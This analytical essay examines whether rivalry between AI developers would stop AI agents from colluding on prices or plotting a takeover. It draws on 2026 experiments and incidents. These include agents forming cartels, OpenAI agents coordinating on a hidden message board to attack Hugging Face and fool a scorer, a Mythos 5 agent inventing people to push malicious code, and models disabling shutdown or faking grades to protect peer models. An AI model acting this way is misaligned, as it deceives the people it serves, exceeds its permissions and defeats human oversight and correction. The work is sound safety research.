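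Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. This made it the cheapest machine on the street and reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64. Sol finished the round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, though a single round can't show how much of that lead came from undercutting the others.

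These models from different developers easily made a deal with each other, but it was worth very little to two of them. This is consistent with the concern that an AI would join a plot only to exploit its partners.

Models' tendency to form cartels has also changed between versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, a later model from the developer of Opus 4.8, was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

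Training choices seem to explain part of this. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recounts that Anthropic traced its models' illegal cartels and lies in the Arena to business-specific training and to training meant to help them resist hostile agents. He says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs still saw some price-fixing, so "disappeared" looks too strong there, but two models from one developer can differ greatly in how readily they collude.

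### Why a change of developer may not break collusion

A seller will keep its price high only if it cares about later profit, can see what its rivals charge and can roughly predict how they will react. The differences between sellers that reduced collusion most in these experiments each removed one of these conditions. An agent that values only the current round has no reason to protect later profit, one without price data can't see a rival's offer to cooperate, and a program whose price jumps around is hard for its rivals to predict.

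Using models from different developers doesn't remove any of them. Lee gave every model the same instructions and the same table of past prices, and the models may have learned similar things about price wars during training. GPT-5 nano was just as unpredictable among copies of itself, so mixing it with other models wasn't the cause.

Outside the laboratory, pricing agents from different developers may also differ in more important ways. Two shops that buy them may get different market data, and their managers may write different instructions. Competition between developers could then weaken collusion indirectly. But customers could create the same differences by giving copies of a single developer's model different tasks and information.

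The evidence against a developer effect isn't strong enough to rule one out. Lee estimates that the index falls by 0.19 when Claude is paired with DeepSeek, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.03. Lee also used the cheapest models available, and stronger ones may be better at finding common ground or at cheating. The Arena has tested stronger models, but in few published rounds.

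### From prices to a takeover

Every agent in these experiments had instructions to make money. An agent that fixes prices cheats customers but does what its employer asked, whereas one that joined a takeover plot would be working against its employer. The experiments therefore can't show whether AIs would want to join one. This matters less for the claim about rivalry, which is about how fast AIs could organise if they were misaligned. But the experiments also gave all the sellers the same aim, and misaligned AIs from different developers might have different aims.

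Price-fixing is easier to coordinate than a takeover because it is repeated. In the pricing games, an agent that misjudges its rivals loses some profit but has hundreds of rounds in which to learn. AIs planning a takeover couldn't rehearse the decisive step and might get only one attempt. The games are better evidence about how AIs might prepare for a takeover, for example by approving one another's bad code in daily reviews, because that cooperation is also repeated.

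The most important difference between price collusion and a takeover plot is probably how visible defection is. Each seller sees in the next round whether another has stopped colluding, while an AI could report a plot in secret. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, hiding one seller's prices from the other cut the price rise from 22% to 7%, and AIs plotting a takeover would often know less about one another than those two sellers did.

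In most of these games, nobody was also trying to stop the collusion. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a monitor that could impose fines, severe collusion became rare, whichever developers' models were playing. People watching for a takeover could threaten far more than a fine, such as shutting down or retraining every AI involved. That should make AIs more cautious about joining, unless they expect their developers to replace them soon anyway. However, the monitor had complete sales figures, and AIs preparing a takeover would try to hide the equivalent evidence.

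A takeover plot also needs an AI to propose it. Gemini set an opening price of $3.00 every time, apparently without considering what it might lose, and when its partner was Claude or DeepSeek, the partner took the larger share of the profit. An AI that suggested a takeover to another company's AI would be taking a much greater risk, because the other AI might report it. AIs may also have no default behavior that starts a takeover plot the way a high opening price starts collusion on prices.

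Other differences make a takeover plot easier than price-fixing. One seller that keeps its price low can break a cartel, which is why one erratic model had so much influence in Lee's markets. A takeover may not need every developer's AIs, so one unreliable model might not stop it. Real agents can also often talk to each other, so the pricing games without communication understate what they can do.

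Because the claim is that rivalry causes delay, how long prices took to settle may matter more than how high they went. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, using models of unequal size barely changed the price but increased the time to settle from 195 rounds to 458, and a fourth seller increased it to 542. Differences between AIs can therefore slow coordination without preventing it. Mixing developers did not clearly slow it, since prices settled in all 20 runs with Gemini and Claude together. The delays were also short by human standards. A run with unequal models took about 22 hours of computing, most of which the models spent producing their answers.

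## How alike the rival providers' models are

A plot that involves more developers' AIs is more likely to leak only if those AIs decide independently whether to report it. If the same flaw keeps every developer's AIs silent, involving more of them adds no protection. This would be a correlated failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause.

### Where the likeness comes from

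Developers train their models on much of the same text, since they all draw on the public internet. They also use similar methods. A model usually learns to predict text first and then to give answers that people rate highly. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) suggest that this second stage may push different models towards the same responses.

Similar training may also produce similar misbehaviour. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other while attacking Hugging Face, and copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Both incidents happened in tests that were supposed to keep the agents apart. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under another agent's direction played an important part. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks Anthropic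 probably uses similar training, but this is unconfirmed.

A developer can also train its model on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. The new model may pick up the rival's mistakes along with its skills. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid customers from building competing models this way, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), so it is hard to know how common distillation is.

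Some shared weaknesses lie outside the models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, warns of poisoned data that gets into every developer's training. It also mentions flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An attacker who found such a flaw might be able to reach agents from several developers at once.

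The market is less varied than the number of sellers suggests. By the end of 2025, Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together had almost 90% of the $37 billion that businesses spent on AI models. If sellers chose developers in those proportions, two sellers picked at random would rely on the same one about 28% of the time. A bank that buys its coding agent from one seller and its code reviewer from another could easily get the same model from both. Start-ups may use a more varied mix of models, since many use open-weight Chinese ones.

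### How often models make the same mistakes

One way to measure the similarity between models is to give them the same multiple-choice questions and look only at the ones they get wrong. Two good models will both get most questions right, so their agreement on those is weak evidence of shared flaws.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a set of 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

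After accounting for factors such as accuracy, the researchers found that models from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

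Random guessing is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

likeness = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The likeness score is 0 if two models agree no more often than this, and 1 if they always agree. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of four-option questions. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90%, their likeness is about 0.46.

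Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in how seven newer models traded shares in 64 invented situations, and whether models shared a provider made no significant difference to how similar they were. Seven models is a small sample, but the trend weakens the case for relying on rivalry, because the models capable of a takeover would be the ones most likely to fail in the same ways.

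People also make the same mistakes as one another. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several developers. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Some correlated failure therefore comes from the task itself, and a new developer's model would be exposed to it too.

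Different models give similar answers even to requests with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

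Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores lack a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are much lower, and collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8. But the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the likeness. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and about 80% of the metaphors for time included a river.

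### What likeness does to a second opinion

When one AI checks another, the danger is that both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept it as

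p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each AI accepts 20% of false claims, two AIs with independent errors both accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for two models from the same family, they both accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average for models from different families, they both accept 8.2%. Halving one AI's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would help more than using different families, lowering the figure to 6.3%.

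The real improvement from mixing families was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the pair came from the same family and 8.9% when it didn't. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%. Someone choosing a checker should probably consider its accuracy before considering who made it.

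Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and calculated how many independent judges they were worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

Nine model judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of equally similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The figures for human judges ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three tests, so people were also far from independent but less alike than the models.

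*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of AIs that wrote and reviewed code over several rounds. They reduced security flaws by up to 50% overall, but some kinds of flaw became more common as the reviewers grew overconfident. Several different models had many of these blind spots, so a bank could have rival developers' AIs review its code and still miss the flaws.

How much the models' similarity matters depends on whether the AI checkers vote or a single objection is enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The majority answer was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. The 98% figure is encouraging because one AI that reports a plot might be enough to expose it. However, people would still have to work out which AI to believe.

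If one honest report is enough to expose a plot, the plot stays hidden only if every checker fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 families on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.3%.

Testing AIs in pairs can miss the risk that they all fail to report the same plot. Suppose three AIs each fail to report half of all plots. All three stay silent on a quarter of plots. On the rest, only one does, and each AI is equally likely to be that one. Any two AIs are then both silent on a quarter of plots, the same rate as if they failed independently. But all three are also silent on a quarter of plots, twice the one-eighth rate expected if they failed independently.

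### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model are more alike than any of these pairs. When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

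Agents that behave alike can also overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, and with no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly one developer's agents can join a coordinated effort. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked at 533 agents that were active on the secret message board while the attack was growing, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The 533 agents were not a random sample, since many had found the board while looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks.

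These results are best treated as an upper limit for a mixed market, because Anthropic's agents shared a model, had nearly identical instructions and often started together. Agents that work for different customers have different instructions and histories, and Anthropic points out that they "won't all be Claudes". It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

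In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks that either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap significantly, but whether the new model came from the same company or another made no reliable difference. A single developer with two quite different models might therefore get much of the benefit that people expect from competition.

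### Going wrong together without a plot

Many AIs could become misaligned at the same time without planning to. Anderson describes two ways this could happen, and neither requires an AI to have a secret goal that it pursues everywhere. An agent might behave well for months and then badly in one situation.

Agents can influence one another. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. Ideas could also spread from one developer's agents to another's, for example through a code repository that both read. Anderson isn't sure how strong this effect is, since many of the agents in the attack had already been trying to cheat. Anderson also cites research that found such spread easy to limit for now.

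A shared environment can also set off the same behaviour in agents that never communicate. Many agents inside a company work on the same codebase, and agents everywhere visit the same popular websites, so a trigger for misbehaviour there could affect all of them at once. Anderson notes that how far this would spread across different developers' models depends on why the trigger works.

Ross and colleagues tested a mild version in a simulated stock market. They showed every AI trader eight false comments claiming that the official estimate of a share's value was 25–30% too high. The traders acted on the comments, and in markets made up entirely of AIs, errors in the share price grew to five to seven times the baseline. The researchers tested two Claude models and Google's Gemini in separate markets, and the comments misled all of them. The traders didn't need to message each other or share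 a plan to push the price in the same wrong direction.

AIs that go wrong together like this have not coordinated, by Carlsmith's definition. But a correlated failure could shorten the coordination delay, because AIs that turn against people at the same time find willing allies sooner and face fewer AIs that would report them. They would still need a plan, and without one they might get in one another's way.

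Anderson sensibly recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family, but Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that such a model is only partly independent of the agents it monitors.

### The secrecy calculation with a shared flaw

The earlier calculation gave a 41% chance that at least one of five groups exposes a plot in a month, if each does so independently with a probability of 10%. Now suppose there is also a probability c that all the groups share a flaw that keeps them silent. With n groups, the chance of exposure becomes

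(1 − c) × (1 − 0.9^n).

| Chance of a shared flaw (c) | One group | Five groups | Fifty groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 7.5% | 31% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 4% | 10% |

With no shared flaw, having five groups instead of one raises the chance of exposure by 31 percentage points. The gain falls to about 15 points if c is 0.5 and to 3 if c is 0.9. Adding more groups can never raise the chance of exposure above 1 − c.

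Similarity between the models also makes a plot less likely to leak over time. Five independent groups have only about a 4% chance of keeping the secret for six months, but if there is a 50% chance that they share a lasting flaw, this rises to 52%. Six months without a leak would therefore not be strong evidence that there was no plot.

Nobody has measured c. As a very rough guide, five judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about two independent judges under Kohli's formula. Two independent groups would expose the plot 19% of the time, about the same as five groups with c at 0.54. But Kohli tested whether models could judge sentences correctly, whereas c depends on whether AIs that know about a plot are willing to report it. Models could make many of the same factual mistakes but have different loyalties, or the reverse.

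A flaw may also affect only some developers. If it is certain to stop three of the five groups from exposing the plot, the other two still have a 19% chance of exposing it in a month. A developer whose training differs from everyone else's could therefore raise the chance of exposure more than several that copy the leader.

### Where models differ, and when likeness helps

Models from different developers behave differently in some ways. Gemini and Claude opened at different prices in the pricing games. In Ross and colleagues' market, an older Gemini model reacted to a wrong share price about 30% more strongly than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

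Even imperfect variety can be useful. Ron and colleagues' programs often failed together, but a majority vote among three of them reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show that customers can seek out models that differ from each other. They compared how 38 models from 20 providers construct their answers, then picked sets of five that construct them differently. In a majority vote, those sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable sets. They think the gain is modest partly because the available models vary so little.

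There is much less evidence on the models' values and refusals than on their mistakes. Versions of Claude differed widely in whether they fought or made peace over the same program, which suggests that training choices can change how a model treats other AIs. If one developer's models can differ that much, rival developers' models probably can too. But these differences don't show that any of the models would refuse to join a takeover.

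Similar models can also share good behaviour. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, adding more AI traders made prices more accurate when the traders had sound information. If one developer found a training method that reliably made AIs honest, the others could copy it, just as they copy methods that cause flaws.

In the earlier example, four developers might each build an AI that sides with people. There was a 76% chance that at least one would succeed and a 99% chance that at least one would fail. If their AIs are so similar that they all succeed or fail together, those chances fall to 30% and 70%. Similarity therefore makes a takeover more likely if one loyal AI is enough to stop it, but less likely if one disloyal AI is enough to carry it out.

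## Whether rivals and their AIs would expose a plot

One loyal AI can stop a takeover only if it learns of the plot and tells somebody who can act. Competition might help because a company gains customers when a rival's product turns out to be dangerous, so it has a reason to look for faults in the rival's AIs and publicise them. Customers who use several developers' AIs can also reward one AI for reporting another.

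A company has less motive to expose a rival's AI if the danger affects the whole industry. If a developer found that a rival's agents were hiding copies of themselves, publishing this could win it the rival's customers but could also lead governments to restrict every developer's agents. The rival would probably look for the same fault in the accuser's models, and might well find it because the models are so alike. A developer that expects this may prefer to warn the rival privately or say nothing.

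### Brin's proposal

David Brin, a science-fiction author who trained as a physicist, wants to set AIs to watch one another. In his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul*, he argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs that cheat or lie. Open societies restrain powerful people by setting lawyer against lawyer and company against company, and Brin would do the same with AIs. In his 2023 blog post *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, he complains that most experts imagine AI as a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob or a single all-powerful machine, and he thinks all three lead to disaster.

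Brin proposes giving each powerful AI a registered name and a permanent home in a particular piece of hardware, so that others could check who had done what. The AIs would have to be about equally strong. An AI that helped stop something bad would earn more memory, processing power or other resources. People and AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that lacked a verified identity, and weaker AIs would need a stronger one to vouch for them. Brin doesn't think people need to define every misdeed in advance, and he hopes the system would keep working as the AIs get smarter. But he admits, "I don't know that it will work."

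Competition between developers creates some of the conditions for exposing a plot. The leading models are close in ability, so none can easily silence the others. But competition doesn't give AI agents fixed identities, and one model can run as thousands of copies that disappear when their tasks end. It also doesn't reward agents for reporting one another.

The rewards could also help a misaligned AI, which might expose a rival group of plotters to get them out of its way and then use the extra computing power it received to advance its own plot.

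Even an AI that wants the reward has to see some evidence of the plot, recognise what it means, report it and reach someone who believes the report. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances of these steps in a given month are 50%, 50%, 80% and 50%. The chance that the AI exposes the plot is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The table shows how improving some of the steps would change this, for one AI and for five that succeed or fail independently.

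| Change | One AI | Five AIs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 41% |
| The AI always reports what it recognises | 12.5% | 49% |
| The AI always sees the evidence | 20% | 67% |
| The AI always sees the evidence and people always believe it | 40% | 92% |

Brin's rewards mainly affect whether an AI chooses to report. They would add little in this example, because the AI was already likely to report and its main problem was getting access and being believed. They would matter far more if AIs almost never reported one another, as happened in July 2026.

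### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking challenges from a test called ExploitGym. The test's creators say that between 30% and 40% of the challenges are impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible challenges looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

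One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They were trying to fool an automated scorer that they thought would read the records of their work. Some hoped to learn how the scorer worked from private data at Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The scorer did not exist, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out.

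About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Agents running on two models therefore worked together, but OpenAI developed both models.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the second agent obeyed.

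No agent took these objections to a human or reported the activity outside the group. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

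If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.5% chance of telling a human, there would be only about a 0.2% chance that all of them stayed silent. But in the earlier secrecy calculation these agents would count as only one or two groups, so their silence is weak evidence of what another developer's agents would have done.

The agents also had no reward for reporting and no obvious person to tell. A developer could easily give every agent a way to contact a human and instructions on when to use it. That might have changed the outcome, but nobody has tested it on these agents in the same situation.

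Rewards might not have been enough, though, because many agents were willing to make sacrifices for the group. In the economists' model of a cartel, each member stays only while it profits from doing so. Some agents on the message board ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test, so that others could learn from them. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. Several of the agents that volunteered believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. But at least one gave up a large remaining budget after other agents urged it to.

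The agents created something like Brin's registered names. After one of them accidentally posted as another, at least 19 began signing their messages in a way that let the others verify the sender. Brin wants verified identities so that AIs can hold one another to account, but such identities also make it easier for conspirators to trust one another.

### How the victim found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Staff then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, which took hours instead of the usual days.

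Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It did not name the providers. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log private. It still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July.

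Having several developers helped the victim here. If one company had made all the capable models and their filters had blocked the work, the analysis would have taken much longer. But GLM-5.2 was useful mainly because Hugging Face could run it without a provider's filters, and a single dominant developer could also publish an open-weight model. People also had to give GLM-5.2 the log and ask what had happened.

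Hugging Face didn't need a commercial motive to act, because agents had broken into its computers. But a plot might not harm an outsider in this way until a late stage. In Cotra's route to takeover, for example, the early steps all happen inside one developer.

The discovery also came too late to stop most of the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents more than a day later.

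None of the agents in the attack came from a rival developer, so we can't tell whether a rival's agents would have joined it or reported it. For the test, OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking. AIs that wanted to take over would probably hide from people more carefully than these agents did. But an agent that went along with cheating might refuse to join a takeover and instead report it.

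### Investigating with a model that took part

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

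The agents also disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, usually as small tests of the technique. The investigators missed these actions in their first search for deception.

OpenAI could also have had a rival developer's model review the transcripts. It would have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did. That model might have shared some of GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots, but it would not have been judging copies of itself.

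The investigators' access depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 selected transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. They had more than 90% of it only on the third visit. They could not question the internal model. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings. A competitor would have seen much less than these independent researchers, whom OpenAI had invited.

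### Mythos 5 and the suspicious maintainer

People also stopped a smaller incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 attempts, the models acted against real people or organisations without AISI's approval.

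| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unapproved actions | Unapproved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment.

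One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI reports no case of an agent exposing another agent, whether from the same developer or a different one.

The activity went on for about three days before AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. The team stopped all the tests within an hour. The alarms came from ordinary network monitoring and from people who were wary of strangers' code, much as they did at Hugging Face. AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases and might not hold against a more capable agent.

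In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) concludes from AISI's instructions that the agents found loopholes in the rules but did not break them. If he is right, an AI watching them might have seen nothing to report. Brin's idea of leaving misdeeds undefined would avoid relying on badly written rules, but the watching AI would then have to judge for itself what people would object to.

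### Models that protect other models

An AI might also recognise a problem and cover it up. Computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested a mild version of this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. In the tests, a model working for an invented company has to grade another model or tidy up files on a server. The model learns from the company's documents that doing the job properly will get the other model shut down or deleted. Nobody asks the first model to prevent this.

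*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study of eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. All eight sometimes protected another model. Some raised the other model's grade, and some switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the model to another server. Google's models had the highest reported rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the other model had previously been cooperative, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model in up to 97% of trials. Some models behaved better when they believed people were watching.

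A model might raise a grade simply because it marks badly. To allow for this, the researchers also ran trials in which the documents didn't mention shutdown, and calculated

effect = share of grades raised with the shutdown rule − share raised without it.

For example, if a model raised 60% of grades with the rule and 15% without it, the effect would be 45 percentage points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and sometimes arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, records refusals separately because they may interfere with human oversight. But people can work around an open refusal by giving the job to someone else. A false grade is worse because they may never discover it.

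These results bear only indirectly on rivalry, because the standard set-up pairs two agents from the same model family, such as a Gemini agent judging "Gemini Agent 2". If models favour others from their own family, that is a reason to have a rival's AI do the checking. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up, includes a version in which the Gemini agent judges "Claude Agent 1" and the Claude agent judges "Gemini Agent 1". This version can test whether the name matters, but not whether two developers' models would work together to hide something, because the other agent exists only as a name and some notes.

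The notes may also influence the result. Before acting, the model reads a memory file about 47 rounds of games it supposedly played with the other agent. The file gives a cooperative partner a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. Since the file is all about this relationship, a model could easily take it as a hint to help a friend. The models did sometimes protect uncooperative partners, though less often, so agents from companies that had competed hard might still cover for one another.

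Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models did this. The models may have been playing a role or overextending their training against causing harm. Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to save themselves when their instructions no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Song said her team's instructions contained no such emphasis.

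Protecting another model is also different from hiding a crime, since in most of the scenarios that model had done nothing worse than perform badly. An AI that covered for a takeover would have to keep it secret. In one of the follow-up's examples, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a file's date so that the company's rules would let it save the other model, then told the company exactly what it had done and why.

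Adding a second AI to monitor the first could also make the first harder to switch off. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another agent, compared with 1% when it didn't.

### When developers test each other

Developers can test one another's models for misbehaviour. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude models avoided false answers partly by refusing to answer, and that they refused up to 70% of questions on some tests of factual accuracy.

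So competitors can find faults in each other's AIs and say so publicly, and both companies were willing to report results that favoured the other. But each had agreed to the exercise, and both tested models that customers could already use. Tests like these might show that a model is inclined to deceive people, but they would not show whether copies of it were already doing so inside its developer's network.

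### Secrecy and suspicion

Competitors could not have tested the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never released it. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack. Competitors had no way to see this. A model could do the most damage unseen while its developer is using it internally, and rivals usually don't see it until after that period.

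Developers have reason to keep their internal records from competitors, because the records can contain customers' data and training methods that a competitor would copy. Antitrust law may also limit what competitors share. An independent evaluator can read the records without passing them on, as Wijk and colleagues did. But an evaluator could do this just as well if there were only one developer, so it isn't an advantage of competition. Competition may make developers less willing to let evaluators publish what they find.

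A competitor that does find evidence of a plot still has to persuade people. An official who hears from one company that another's AIs are plotting will wonder whether the accuser just wants the other company's customers. An AI that is rewarded for reports may also invent them. Rewarding only confirmed reports, as Brin suggests, would help, but officials could still miss the real warnings among many honest mistakes.

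Suppose one AI system in 1,000 is secretly plotting, and a rival's AI reports 90% of the plotters but also wrongly accuses 1% of the innocent systems. Out of 100,000 systems, it correctly reports 90 and falsely accuses 999. Only about 8% of its accusations are true, so an official who ignored one would usually be right.

A second AI can make the accusations much more believable if it makes different mistakes.

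| Who accuses the system | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|
| One AI | 8% |
| Two AIs with independent errors | 89% |
| Two AIs whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 | 24% |

The correlation of 0.26 is the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from different families on the simpler task of spotting false statements. If it also applied to spotting plots, an accusation backed by two developers' AIs would still be wrong about three times in four. Such an accusation would justify an investigation but not shutting down a company's systems.

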